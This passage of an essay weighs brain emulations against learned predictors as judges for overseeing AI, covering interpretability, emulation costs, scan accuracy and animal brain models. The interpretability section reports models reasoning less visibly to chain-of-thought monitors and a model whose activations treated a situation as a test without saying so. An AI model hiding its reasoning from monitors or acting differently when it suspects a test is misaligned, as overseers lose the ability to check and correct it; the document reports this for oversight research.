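Christiano has also doubted that predicting a person requires copying the physical brain. In an online discussion, someone argued that human minds are fragile, because a small dose of LSD or slight interference with the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, can transform a person's behaviour. They argued that a simulated person might therefore go wrong as easily as a machine's definition of human values. Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions and observation quickly rules it out. He wrote that the way a brain is physically represented makes little difference to the predictions someone would make. Flipping random bits would wreck a computer too, but that hardly matters to someone predicting what the computer will do, unless they expect the bits to flip.

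A learned predictor may well be good enough if, as Christiano suggests, the machine only has to predict that people would want it to ask them. This argument is weaker if the machine has to predict ratings of unfamiliar actions, because a wrong model can be ruled out only in situations that someone has observed. The copying argument starts from predictors that agree on every past case but disagree on the next.

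The memo also argues that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning, and that researchers have "much greater visibility" into their internal states. If so, a learned predictor would be easier to inspect than an emulated judge.

One kind of visibility comes from reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor might not last. By December 2026 that opportunity was shrinking. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6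 Sol.

The other kind comes from examining activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a network's mechanisms completely, but Lindsey says that over the past year it has turned towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

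Both teams still look inside models, and some of their methods work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Descriptions that lose information lead to poor reconstructions, so training makes them more informative. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

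Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about complete explanations. According to Cammarata, researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and earlier networks looked tangled largely because of fixable design faults. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, they could easily interpret 99–100% of that layer's neurons.

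An emulation would also be software, and its operators could record every simulated neuron as easily as Anthropic records activations. The difference is in the tools for interpreting those recordings. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues starts with copies of the model under study, which can already write English. Nobody can turn a brain emulation into its own translator that way, and every hour of its activity would be expensive to produce. So the memo is probably right that people could inspect a learned predictor more easily. But Anthropic doesn't yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be its main safeguard, even though it uses them in working monitors. Inspection with tools of that reliability could catch many bad predictors, but it wouldn't justify much confidence in one that passes.

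### What an emulation would cost and when it could arrive

The memo's last objection is practical. It estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. Schons estimates that creating the first emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars.

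| Estimate | Figure | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per emulation (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*) | 10,000–40,000 | Memory for the synapses, and how many weak synapses modellers can delete |
| Running cost (the same memo) | $20,000–80,000 an hour | The number of chips and their rental price |
| One brain scan (the same memo) | About $4 billion | Fast microscopes reaching a resolution they don't yet have |
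| Time needed once advanced AI exists (the same memo) | Six months at the very best, more probably over a year | AI removing every delay except the physical ones |
| First human emulation (Schons) | Tens of billions of dollars, late 2040s | Success with smaller brains first, and only modest help from AI |

The chip estimate starts from a model of 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Updating every synapse at every step would take about 200,000 chips for the arithmetic alone. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so the program can avoid most of that work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Memory then becomes the limit. The synapse data, including what the emulation needs for learning, would fill about 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 chips at 80 gigabytes each. The lower figures assume that modellers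 can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation.

Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, but for the simplest possible model neurons and with the chips spending most of their time moving data, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in 2024 ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of normal speed. They guessed the wiring and used far fewer synapses than a real brain has. At that speed, an hour of the judge's thought would take five days and cost about $3.4 million at the memo's rental price.

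The costs of scanning are just as uncertain. The memo's $4 billion estimate assumes that engineers can combine an existing fast microscope with a newer method of swelling and staining tissue. The memo estimates that scanning with today's electron microscopes would cost closer to $100 billion. Schons gets a similar figure for the first human wiring diagram by multiplying the expected price of a mouse's by a thousand. A total budget of tens of billions therefore assumes that prices will fall.

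Schons's late-2040s date depends on first accurately emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young fish's, and then a mouse's. Schons also allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people. It would not be a copy of any one person, so it could not serve as an emulated judge for a particular overseer.

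The memo's much shorter schedule begins only when very advanced AI exists. It assumes that such AI could quickly trace the neurons and design the experiments, leaving the chemistry, tests on mice and the human scan. Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply through dozens of dependent steps, many of which take as long as the chemistry does. Even if the memo is right, people would need to oversee a very advanced AI for a year or so without the judge. The judge is less necessary if they can do that reliably, and if they can't, an AI that nobody has reliably overseen would be building it.

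The memo's author therefore expects emulations to matter mainly if governments halt AI development worldwide, and gives only a 1% chance to a world in which such a halt takes place and emulations are useful. Spending money early would help little. Suppose a halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and an emulation takes T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months, and the probability of that is about

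$$\Delta h e^{-hT}$$

The probability is highest when h = 1/T. By the memo's estimate, $100 million spent now would save about 0.3 months of a twelve-month project, so the probability is at most 0.9%. The estimate of time saved is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody knows how much of today's neuroscience an advanced AI would still need.

Consulting the judge only on rare occasions answers the objection about running costs. At normal speed, one four-hour session would cost $160,000. The comparison of two actions described earlier, with 128 sessions for each, would take 1,024 hours and cost about $41 million. According to the memo, emulations might run up to five times faster on the same chips, which would reduce this to about $8 million. That is too much for everyday household decisions, but a government deciding whether to permit an irreversible use of AI might readily pay it.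 Between sessions, the chips could do other work, and storing a 3.5-petabyte saved state would cost about $70,000 a month at the cloud prices the memo uses.

However, using the judge rarely would not make it available any sooner, and it would spread the construction cost over fewer questions. If the judge cost $20 billion to create, that would be $20 million per consultation over a thousand consultations, or $200 million over a hundred. Something also has to decide which questions reach the judge. If a learned predictor does the sorting, a dangerous action that it misclassifies as routine never reaches the judge. Sorting is still easier than judging, because the predictor can refer every doubtful case. A hundred needless referrals, at one session each, would add $16 million to the cost.

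## How accurate a scan must be to preserve a person's judgement

The price of a brain scan depends on how much detail it has to record, and nobody yet knows how much is needed to preserve a person's judgement. Perfect accuracy is unattainable. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky points out that the brain is almost certainly chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its state grow until they change what it does. If an error of one part in a billion doubled every ten milliseconds, it would grow to full size in thirty doublings, or 0.3 seconds, after which the copy's neurons would fire at different times from the original's.

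Even the original brain would not always give the same action the same rating, because its neurons are noisy. The copy's makers therefore have to decide which differences to allow. If the overseer's ratings of the same action vary by about 0.2 between sessions, a copy that gives 0.6 on a day when the overseer would have given 0.8 may be working perfectly. But a copy that rates risky medicines 0.1 too high on average has a fault, even though that error is smaller.

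### Random errors and errors in one direction

Yudkowsky calls a simulation adequate if it serves its purpose almost as well as the original would. To apply that standard, the makers must already know which changes to a person matter, which is partly a question of values. Faithfulness is a stricter, more mechanical standard that requires following the brain's parts so closely that harmful changes are excluded, along with many harmless ones. A faithful simulation would preserve the overseer's taste in coffee as carefully as their dislike of cheating, so nobody would have to explain to a machine why the dislike of cheating matters more.

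Even a faithful simulation has to leave out some detail, since no computer could track every quark in a brain. A rule to preserve whatever the brain computes doesn't settle which details can be dropped. For example, a brain's activity determines whether its total number of synapse activations is odd or even, so the brain arguably computes that too, but nobody would mind if the simulation got it wrong.

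Yudkowsky warns that a scan could keep the error in each neuron and synapse within a set limit and still have a large fault overall. A change no bigger than thermal noise looks harmless in any one neuron, but the changes could have a serious effect if they all push in the same direction. The serotonin error described earlier would be an example if every synapse released slightly too much, rather than some too much and others too little.

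The arithmetic shows how much this matters. A neuron adds up N equal inputs, and the copy gets each of them wrong by a typical relative error ε. If ρ is the correlation between any two of those errors, the typical relative error in the total is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{N}+\rho}$$

For 10,000 inputs with 1% errors, this gives:

| Relation between the errors | ρ | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
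| Independent | 0 | 0.01% |
| Very slightly related | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Identical | 1 | 1% |

Errors mostly cancel if they're independent, but a shared error doesn't cancel at all. The middle row is worrying because a correlation of 0.01 makes the total ten times less accurate but is too small to notice by comparing a few synapses. A shared error also carries over to the next neuron, whose inputs are all wrong in the same direction.

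Technicians could find a uniform error by averaging over thousands of synapses, but an uneven one is harder to find. A scan might make synapses 1% too strong in the circuits the overseer uses to anticipate reward and 1% too weak in those they use to anticipate guilt. The average strength would be right and every synapse would be within its limit, but the copy would generally be a little more easily tempted than the overseer. The technicians would notice only if they compared those circuits, so they would need to know which circuits shape a person's judgement.

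### What a scan might have to record

Microscopes record wiring best, but electron microscopy often misses gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons. Wiring also differs between individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Copying a particular overseer may therefore require a map of that person's own wiring, or much of the variation may make no difference, since the worms behave so similarly.

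A wiring map doesn't show how neurons behave. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the current each synapse passes or its delay (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

How accurate a scan must be depends largely on proteins in the neuron's outer membrane, including the receptors that detect chemical signals. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple guesses that at least dozens of kinds differ enough to matter, and that a scan would have to measure how densely each kind covers each part of the cell. Electron microscopes show shapes but can't tell most of these proteins apart. Researchers can distinguish them with fluorescent labels in tissue that has been expanded, and have used repeated staining to show more than 20 proteins in one sample of mouse brain. Dalrymple was about 70% confident that labelling enough membrane proteins would be a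 serious obstacle.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested an easier method, in which software recognises a neuron's type from its shape and looks up how it behaves. This would work if the brain contains only a few hundred types of neuron and all neurons of a type behave alike. Dalrymple doubts it, because he thinks the brain stores much of its memory as relative receptor densities at particular synapses, so two neurons of the same type could hold different memories. He allows that a synapse's size might reveal its strength, in which case much faster X-ray scanning would be enough.

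Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one class of neuromodulator. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others reacted, covering 23,433 pairs. Biologists had known the worm's wiring for more than thirty years, but the signals often took routes not expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

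Glia, the brain's main cells besides neurons, affect how synapses work and how fast signals travel. Dalrymple estimated about a 30% chance that they would be an obstacle. Sandberg thought they might do a good deal of slow computation, which would need more memory than processing power, but said there was little research on them compared with neurons.

A person's judgement also depends on the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, which earlier maps had omitted. A human emulation would need software to supply a heartbeat, hormones, hunger and tiredness. If the overseer partly recognises a bad plan by a sinking feeling in the stomach, the software would have to supply that too.

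Finally, an emulation needs the rules of plasticity, by which a brain learns and remembers. A scan captures the brain at a single moment, so it may show how strong a synapse is but not how another hour of thought would change it.

### The argument from fast thinking

Dalrymple argues that scanners can ignore most of the brain's chemistry, including the chemical marks on its DNA. The argument goes:

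1. People can react to things in a fraction of a second.
2. Each neuron involved must respond faster still.
3. In so short a time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse.
4. Everything else in the process must therefore be electrical.
5. In brain tissue, voltage differences exist only across membranes.
6. So all the processing behind a thought depends on membranes and synapses.

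He doesn't conclude that their shapes are enough, so he wants to measure the proteins too. He also partly concedes the point about glia, but expects anything they compute to depend on their own membranes.

The third step depends on how long the thinking lasts. A small signalling molecule diffuses through brain tissue with a coefficient D of very roughly 300 square micrometres per second, and in time t it typically travels √(2Dt). That is about 17 micrometres in half a second, around the width of a neuron's cell body. In the four hours an emulated judge might spend on a question, it is about 3 millimetres, if nothing breaks the molecule down first. Four hours is also long enough for cells to build new proteins.

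One commenter objected to Dalrymple's plan on the grounds that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may need lasting changes to synapses. Another pointed out that some learning happens outside membranes and synapses. When a worm learns to prefer a new temperature, it adjusts signalling inside a neuron, which takes several hours and requires new proteins. Dalrymple replied that he had often said that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. His argument therefore supports at most a frozen emulation, which reproduces neural activity but leaves out plasticity.

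It helps to separate the brain's processes by how long they take:

| Time | What changes | State of knowledge | What a judge would use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Voltages and firing | Equations that have passed decades of tests, though the detail each neuron needs is uncertain | Reading, recalling, reacting |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or tire | Workable models | Following a sentence |
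| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Models that fit laboratory stimulation but may not fit natural activity | Remembering at the end of a session what it read at the start |
| Days to weeks | Connections form and disappear | Poorest | Learning a new subject |

Researchers know less about the items lower in the table. This is partly because a detailed scan destroys the tissue, so they can't see how the same synapse looked an hour earlier.

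Errors in the first and third rows would probably look different from each other. Ordinary thinking can survive a lot of damage, and many people who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can still reason and talk. Plasticity is easier to disturb without anyone noticing at first. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common sedative, may hold a normal conversation and remember none of it the next day. A judge with faulty plasticity could likewise sound like the overseer for the first few minutes but go wrong by the third hour.

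### When judgement changes and reasoning doesn't

Studies of people with brain damage give some idea of what a subtle fault might do. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for social emotions. They compared the answers with those of twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with none. The six patients had normal intelligence, reasoned normally and could state moral rules correctly.

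The groups mostly agreed, including about harmful acts that almost everyone rejects. They disagreed about acts in which someone personally harms one individual to save several others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group of people in hiding. The six patients were clearly more willing to approve of these acts. Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar difference in seven other patients the same year, and in 2011 Thomas, Croft and Tranel found that such patients were also more willing to harm a relative to save strangers. Kahane and Shackel objected in 2008 that many of the original scenarios didn't set a utilitarian answer against a non-utilitarian one. That casts doubt on calling the patients' answers utilitarian, but their answers were still unusual. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the groups were so small.

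A drug can produce a smaller change. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and colleagues gave 24 healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels at synapses. On other days the same people took a placebo or a drug that acts on noradrenaline, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken. On citalopram, they were less willing to approve of personally harming one person to save several. The shift was modest, and stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

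A later experiment by Crockett and colleagues (2015) used real choices about money and mildly painful electric shocks. It supports the general finding but not every detail.

| Money given up to prevent one shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| To oneself | 35p | 60p |
| To a stranger | 44p | 73p |

Citalopram made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, including themselves, so its effect may not be specifically moral, but it was large enough to reverse decisions. At these average prices, someone offered £60 to let a stranger receive 100 shocks would accept after the placebo and refuse after citalopram. A sane and thoughtful person could give either answer, though the overseer would give only one of them.

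In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation reduces the role of beliefs in moral judgments*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) applied magnetic pulses to a region above and behind the right ear that helps people work out what others believe. In one experiment, eight people received 25 minutes of pulses before judging a set of stories, and in another, twelve people received short bursts while judging. Some stories described failed attempts to harm someone. In one, a woman puts powder she believes is poison into a friend's coffee, but it is sugar. People judged these attempts as more permissible after pulses to this region than after pulses to a nearby area. The pulses weakened the influence of intentions on their judgments but did not remove it.

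Twenty people are too few to measure such an effect precisely. In 2015, Sellaro and colleagues used a weak electric current instead. People whose right temporoparietal junction received the stimulating form of the current blamed others less for accidents than people who received the inhibiting form or a sham. This result also suggests that the region affects how much weight people give to intentions, but the study used a different kind of story, so it isn't a direct replication.

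Together these studies make it more plausible that an emulation could speak fluently, solve logic puzzles and recite the overseer's principles, yet give different ratings from the overseer. The citalopram results suggest that a brain-wide error in a single chemical might be enough to cause this. But the studies provide little evidence about how likely such an error is or how large it would have to be. Destroying a brain region is far cruder than mismeasuring some receptors. A living brain also adjusts to a disturbance over days or weeks, whereas a reset emulation would start every session with the same uncorrected fault. And no experiment on people can change every synapse by 1% and measure the effect on their opinions.

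### How far emulation has got in animals

Attempts to model animal brains provide more direct evidence. The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey, except on the fly's wiring, where it uses newer work.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What the models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from several individuals | Crawling towards food in a zigzag |
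| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing still under correction | Control of eye position, holding still in a current |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Feeding and grooming circuits, responses to movement |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Responses of the visual cortex to films |

The worm has the smallest nervous system of the four, yet forty years after biologists published its wiring, no one has emulated it faithfully. The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's neurons and 14 kinds of ion channel, the pores that carry current through a membrane. Its makers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the others. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model crawls convincingly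 but doesn't learn, and no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as the first test of models built from measurements of molecules, wiring and activity together.

The best evidence that wiring alone can reproduce much of what a brain does comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They based each connection's strength on its number of synapses, and its sign on a prediction of whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that strongly stimulating the neurons that taste sugar would drive a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

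Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's predictions matched about 91% of 164 experimental results. It identified neurons that drive feeding and grooming, and correctly indicated that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The model leaves out gap junctions and most neuromodulation, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, so much of the missing detail evidently doesn't matter for circuits like these.

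Two other papers suggest the same. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a model, built only from the fly's wiring and the geometry of its eyes, that can tell which of two colours has more dots. Randomly rewired versions with the same total length of wiring and the same mix of long and short connections always did slightly worse. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends Shiu's approach to 172,433 neurons of the brain and nerve cord in a simulated body, and keeps the earlier model's published values for every parameter.

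A different group linked a map of the fruit fly's nerve cord to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles, using machine learning to help predict how the circuits behave. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that when the researchers prompted the simulated fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

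These successes involve simple behaviour, and The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that most published models had predicted functions that researchers already understood from recordings. A moving body is also poor evidence of an accurate brain, because training can make the wrong animal's brain control it. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a fly body controlled by a simulated fly brain and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, though its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the project a work in progress. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could control a fly's body too. Mineault found a similar weakness in a popular demonstration of a fly brain playing a video game. Its maker had trained it heavily on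 one piece of music, and it made little use of its visual input.

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) notes that networks with identical wiring can behave differently if their cells have different properties. It compares the wiring of a fly larva's brain with scrambled versions that keep coarse features, such as how many connections each neuron has. These features largely determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines some patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning, and how inputs travel through the brain.

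*FlyHack* (2026) tests a well-known model of the fly's visual system. The model's makers took its wiring from a connectome and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. *FlyHack* finds that the circuits responsible for a given result vary from one trained version to another. It concludes that a connectome makes rival explanations easier to test but doesn't narrow them to one. If training had to supply the unknown values in an emulated judge, the trust problem would return even if the emulation had the overseer's exact wiring.

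Research on larger brains is less advanced but supports the same caution. A model of about 3,000 neurons from one zebrafish's brainstem correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. A detailed model of the mouse visual cortex matched the firing rates of real neurons, but later researchers found that its pattern of electrical currents was wrong. To fix this, they had to change the strengths of its connections and add feedback from other brain areas. A model can therefore closely match one kind of measurement even if its internal workings are wrong.

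Results in flies may also make human emulation look more promising than it is. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the cortex of mammals. An overseer's judgement probably depends heavily on what that person has learned. None of these models reproduces the learned preferences of a particular animal.

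### What would settle the level of detail

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals and measuring as much as possible in each one, including its activity while alive and its wiring and molecules after death. Researchers could use this data to build a detailed model, then remove one component at a time and check whether the model still predicted new behaviour. If the predictions stayed accurate without glia but failed without neuropeptides, for example, a scan could leave out glia but would have to include neuropeptides.

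An emulated judge should be tested on whether it reproduces differences between individuals. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could record the habits of 40 flies, scan them, and ask a second team to predict each fly's preferred direction from its emulation alone. A model of a generic fly would be right about 20 times. The chance of getting 30 or more right by guessing is about 1 in 900, so such a score would show that the scans had captured something individual. The test would take a lot of labour, since correcting the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years. Learned preferences would make an even better test. Worms can learn to seek or avoid a smell, and an emulation of a trained worm should do the same without anyone telling the modellers what the worm had learned.

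Dalrymple's question about membrane proteins needs a separate experiment. Researchers would label the proteins in samples from every region of a human brain and check whether the shapes of neurons and synapses predict protein densities. If they do, the full scan could record only shapes; otherwise, such a scan would leave out part of what the overseer has learned.

Emulating a mouse or a rat could come closest to testing judgement itself. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found in 2020 that many rats will give up a lever they prefer if pressing it shocks another rat. An emulation of a particular rat should predict how much food that rat would give up to avoid shocking another, and how a dose of citalopram would change that amount. Correct predictions would be good evidence that the scan had recorded the kind of detail that the drugs in the human studies alter. It would still be uncertain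 whether the result applied to people, because the human cortex is far larger and people can change their minds in response to arguments.

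## Partial and low-fidelity emulations

The first working model of a human brain will probably be incomplete, because some of the brain's processes are much harder to measure than others. Its builders could leave those processes out, guess how they work, or train a network to stand in for them. Brown, a scientist whom MIT's McGovern Institute interviewed about emulation, says scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. Each kind of incomplete emulation undermines a different part of the copying argument.

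| Kind | What engineers copy | What happens to the rest | Where the copying argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen emulation | Wiring and electrical behaviour | They leave out lasting changes to synapses | The emulation lacks something the overseer uses in long thought |
| Valuation circuits alone | Circuits behind drives and feelings | A trained network has to understand the action | The copy omits most of what produces a rating |
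| Whole-brain model with trained gaps | Whatever the scan records | Training supplies it | The trained parts may act differently in new cases |
| Distilled network | Nothing directly | Training on an emulation's output supplies everything | There are no brain parts to compare with tissue |
| Network trained on brain recordings | Nothing directly | Training on recorded activity supplies everything | It has to extrapolate, like any learned predictor |

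### Freezing the brain's connections

According to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple has compared a frozen emulation, which leaves out plasticity, to the patient H.M. In 1953, a surgeon removed part of each of H.M.'s temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could still talk, reason and recall much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no new memories of events. He once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by constantly rehearsing it, then forgot it as soon as his attention shifted.

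Comparing a frozen emulation to H.M. understates the emulation's limits. H.M.'s remaining synapses could still change, and over several days he got better at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. An emulation whose synapses are fixed couldn't learn even a skill like this.

Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, points out that people can do a lot without changing their synapses, such as answering questions about an upside-down purple tree by combining things they already know. But he thought in 2023 that GPT-4 did this about as well as a human, so he saw little use for an emulation that couldn't work out anything new over days or weeks. Another participant imagined scanning an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on the way into the exam, and guessed that a copy with frozen synapses would do about as well as the original.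 Byrnes had no firm opinion, but said the medallist had done much of the figuring out during the months of practice beforehand.

His remark suggests that a frozen emulation would be more useful for judging actions than for doing research. An overseer's dislike of cheating took years to form, and a good enough scan would capture it. A frozen emulation might therefore report accurately what the overseer would think of an action after considering it for two minutes. It wouldn't reliably report what they would think after four hours of reading, because it would forget much of what it had read.

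### Copying only the circuits that value things

Engineers might instead copy only the circuits that make some outcomes feel good and others bad. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, including calculating the reward signals that drive learning. He thinks human social instincts depend on these two regions, and he wants neuroscientists to find out how those instincts work so that people who build brain-like AI will know how to give it a drive such as compassion.

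The valuation circuits couldn't judge a proposal alone. Before an overseer can feel alarm about counterfeit medicine, other parts of the brain have to work out that the pills are fake and that someone might swallow them. If a trained network did this instead and mistook the pills for cheap but real medicine, the copied circuits would respond as they do to a bargain. People would have to trust the network that interprets the action, which is no easier than trusting one that rates it. The network would also have to send its conclusions in the same form as the signals these circuits received from the cortex of the person they were copied from.

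Even finding the circuits would take a long time. Byrnes estimates that this part of the brain contains a few thousand groups of neurons with different jobs, and that researchers carefully study about ten more each year. At that rate, studying 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He hopes a wiring map would show which groups to study first, though the map alone wouldn't show which ones produce compassion.

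### Filling the gaps by training

A more likely project is a whole-brain model that uses measurements where they exist and machine learning everywhere else. Its supporters hope that low-resolution recordings, behaviour and the performance of the whole model will together provide enough information to model the parts that haven't been measured.

Critics reply that every gap filled this way weakens the case for trusting the emulation:

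1. People have reason to trust an emulation because it runs the same processes as a human, including those that make humans care about one another.
2. When builders can't measure a process, they train a substitute until the whole model works well.
3. It is much easier to find a substitute that works than to find the one that humans use.
4. It is also easier to train for usefulness than for being human-like or good. Training on imitation doesn't solve this, since language models can imitate people fairly accurately without generalising as people do.
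5. Training therefore makes the model more capable but little or no more human, and trust in the original person carries over less and less as training supplies more of the model.

For example, a near-copy might behave just like the original over 30 seconds, even though its builders couldn't measure how human neurons learn and instead trained other learning rules that work about as well. Each thought changes the near-copy slightly differently from how it would have changed the human. Later thoughts build on those changes, so the near-copy gradually becomes more alien without becoming less capable. An overseer who spent four hours, 480 times as long, reading about a risky investment might grow more uneasy, while the near-copy stayed calm because it had learned different lessons from the same pages.

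The critics' third step is weaker when builders can check each part against a correct answer. Zanichelli and colleagues would rather learn from well-studied animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour. They cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which found that the size of a synapse in a mouse's cortex reliably predicts its strength. Such a rule is also fitted to data, but researchers can compare each prediction with a real synapse rather than check only whether the whole brain seems to work.

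### Checking a trained part against real cells

Replacing a neuron with a trained artificial one wouldn't change the overseer's verdict if both gave the same output for every possible sequence of inputs, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals. But experimenters can test only some sequences, and a neuron's response depends on what happened to it earlier, so the two could still differ on untested sequences.

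Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained models to predict the behaviour of a simulated neuron whose equations they knew. The equations, published in 1952, describe how a squid's nerve fibre fires. They contain three hidden quantities, called gates, that control the flow of current. The researchers generated 2,600 simulated experiments and gave the models only the currents and voltages. They then tested whether they could work out the gates from the trained models' internal variables.

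| Internal variables | Accuracy for the gates in familiar kinds of experiment | Accuracy in new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 6 | Not compared here | 0.84 |

In some tests, the score for the fastest gate was above 0.99, where 1 means perfect recovery, yet the model implied the wrong rates of change for it. So engineers could find the right quantities inside a trained part even though the part had not learned the right rules. But even with six variables, the models predicted the exact number of spikes only about half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that a part could pass every test of its outward behavior and still have learned the wrong rules.

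A wiring map can make training more reliable. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) studied a simulated young zebrafish with 36 neural units that respond to moving patterns. They used a language model to write and improve programs that predicted the units' activity. The best program beat standard forecasting methods on familiar patterns, but it failed on a new one and had the wrong connections between units. When the researchers supplied information about which units were connected, the search found a program that also worked on the new pattern and closely matched the true connections.

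This result is more encouraging than *FlyHack*, which found that a fly's wiring left several explanations open. This may be because the fly model was trained to detect motion, whereas the zebrafish programs had to match the activity of every unit. *Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Performance and Intrinsic Population Dynamics* (2020) similarly found that networks trained only to produce the right muscle signals generalised significantly worse than networks that also had to reproduce neural activity.

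Checks of this kind need a record of the part's inputs. When Lueckmann and colleagues removed the fish's visual input, even the true circuit made worse predictions than a crude forecast from past averages. An engineer who tested a trained brain region without recording all the signals entering it might choose a wrong model over the right one.

Even a very thorough test can miss the conditions that matter. If a trained neuron model passes a million random tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in a million under similar conditions, which is far below a real neuron's ordinary noise. But if all the tests used neurons in a dish without stress hormones, the model could still fail when the overseer is frightened. If the emulation uses the same model in billions of places, they could all fail together, and their errors would not cancel out.

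Slow changes in neurons are the hardest to check. To learn how a neuron changes over several hours, researchers can grow it in a dish, stimulate it, and then destroy it to measure the result, so each neuron provides only one end point. Nobody knows how many such measurements an emulation would need, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

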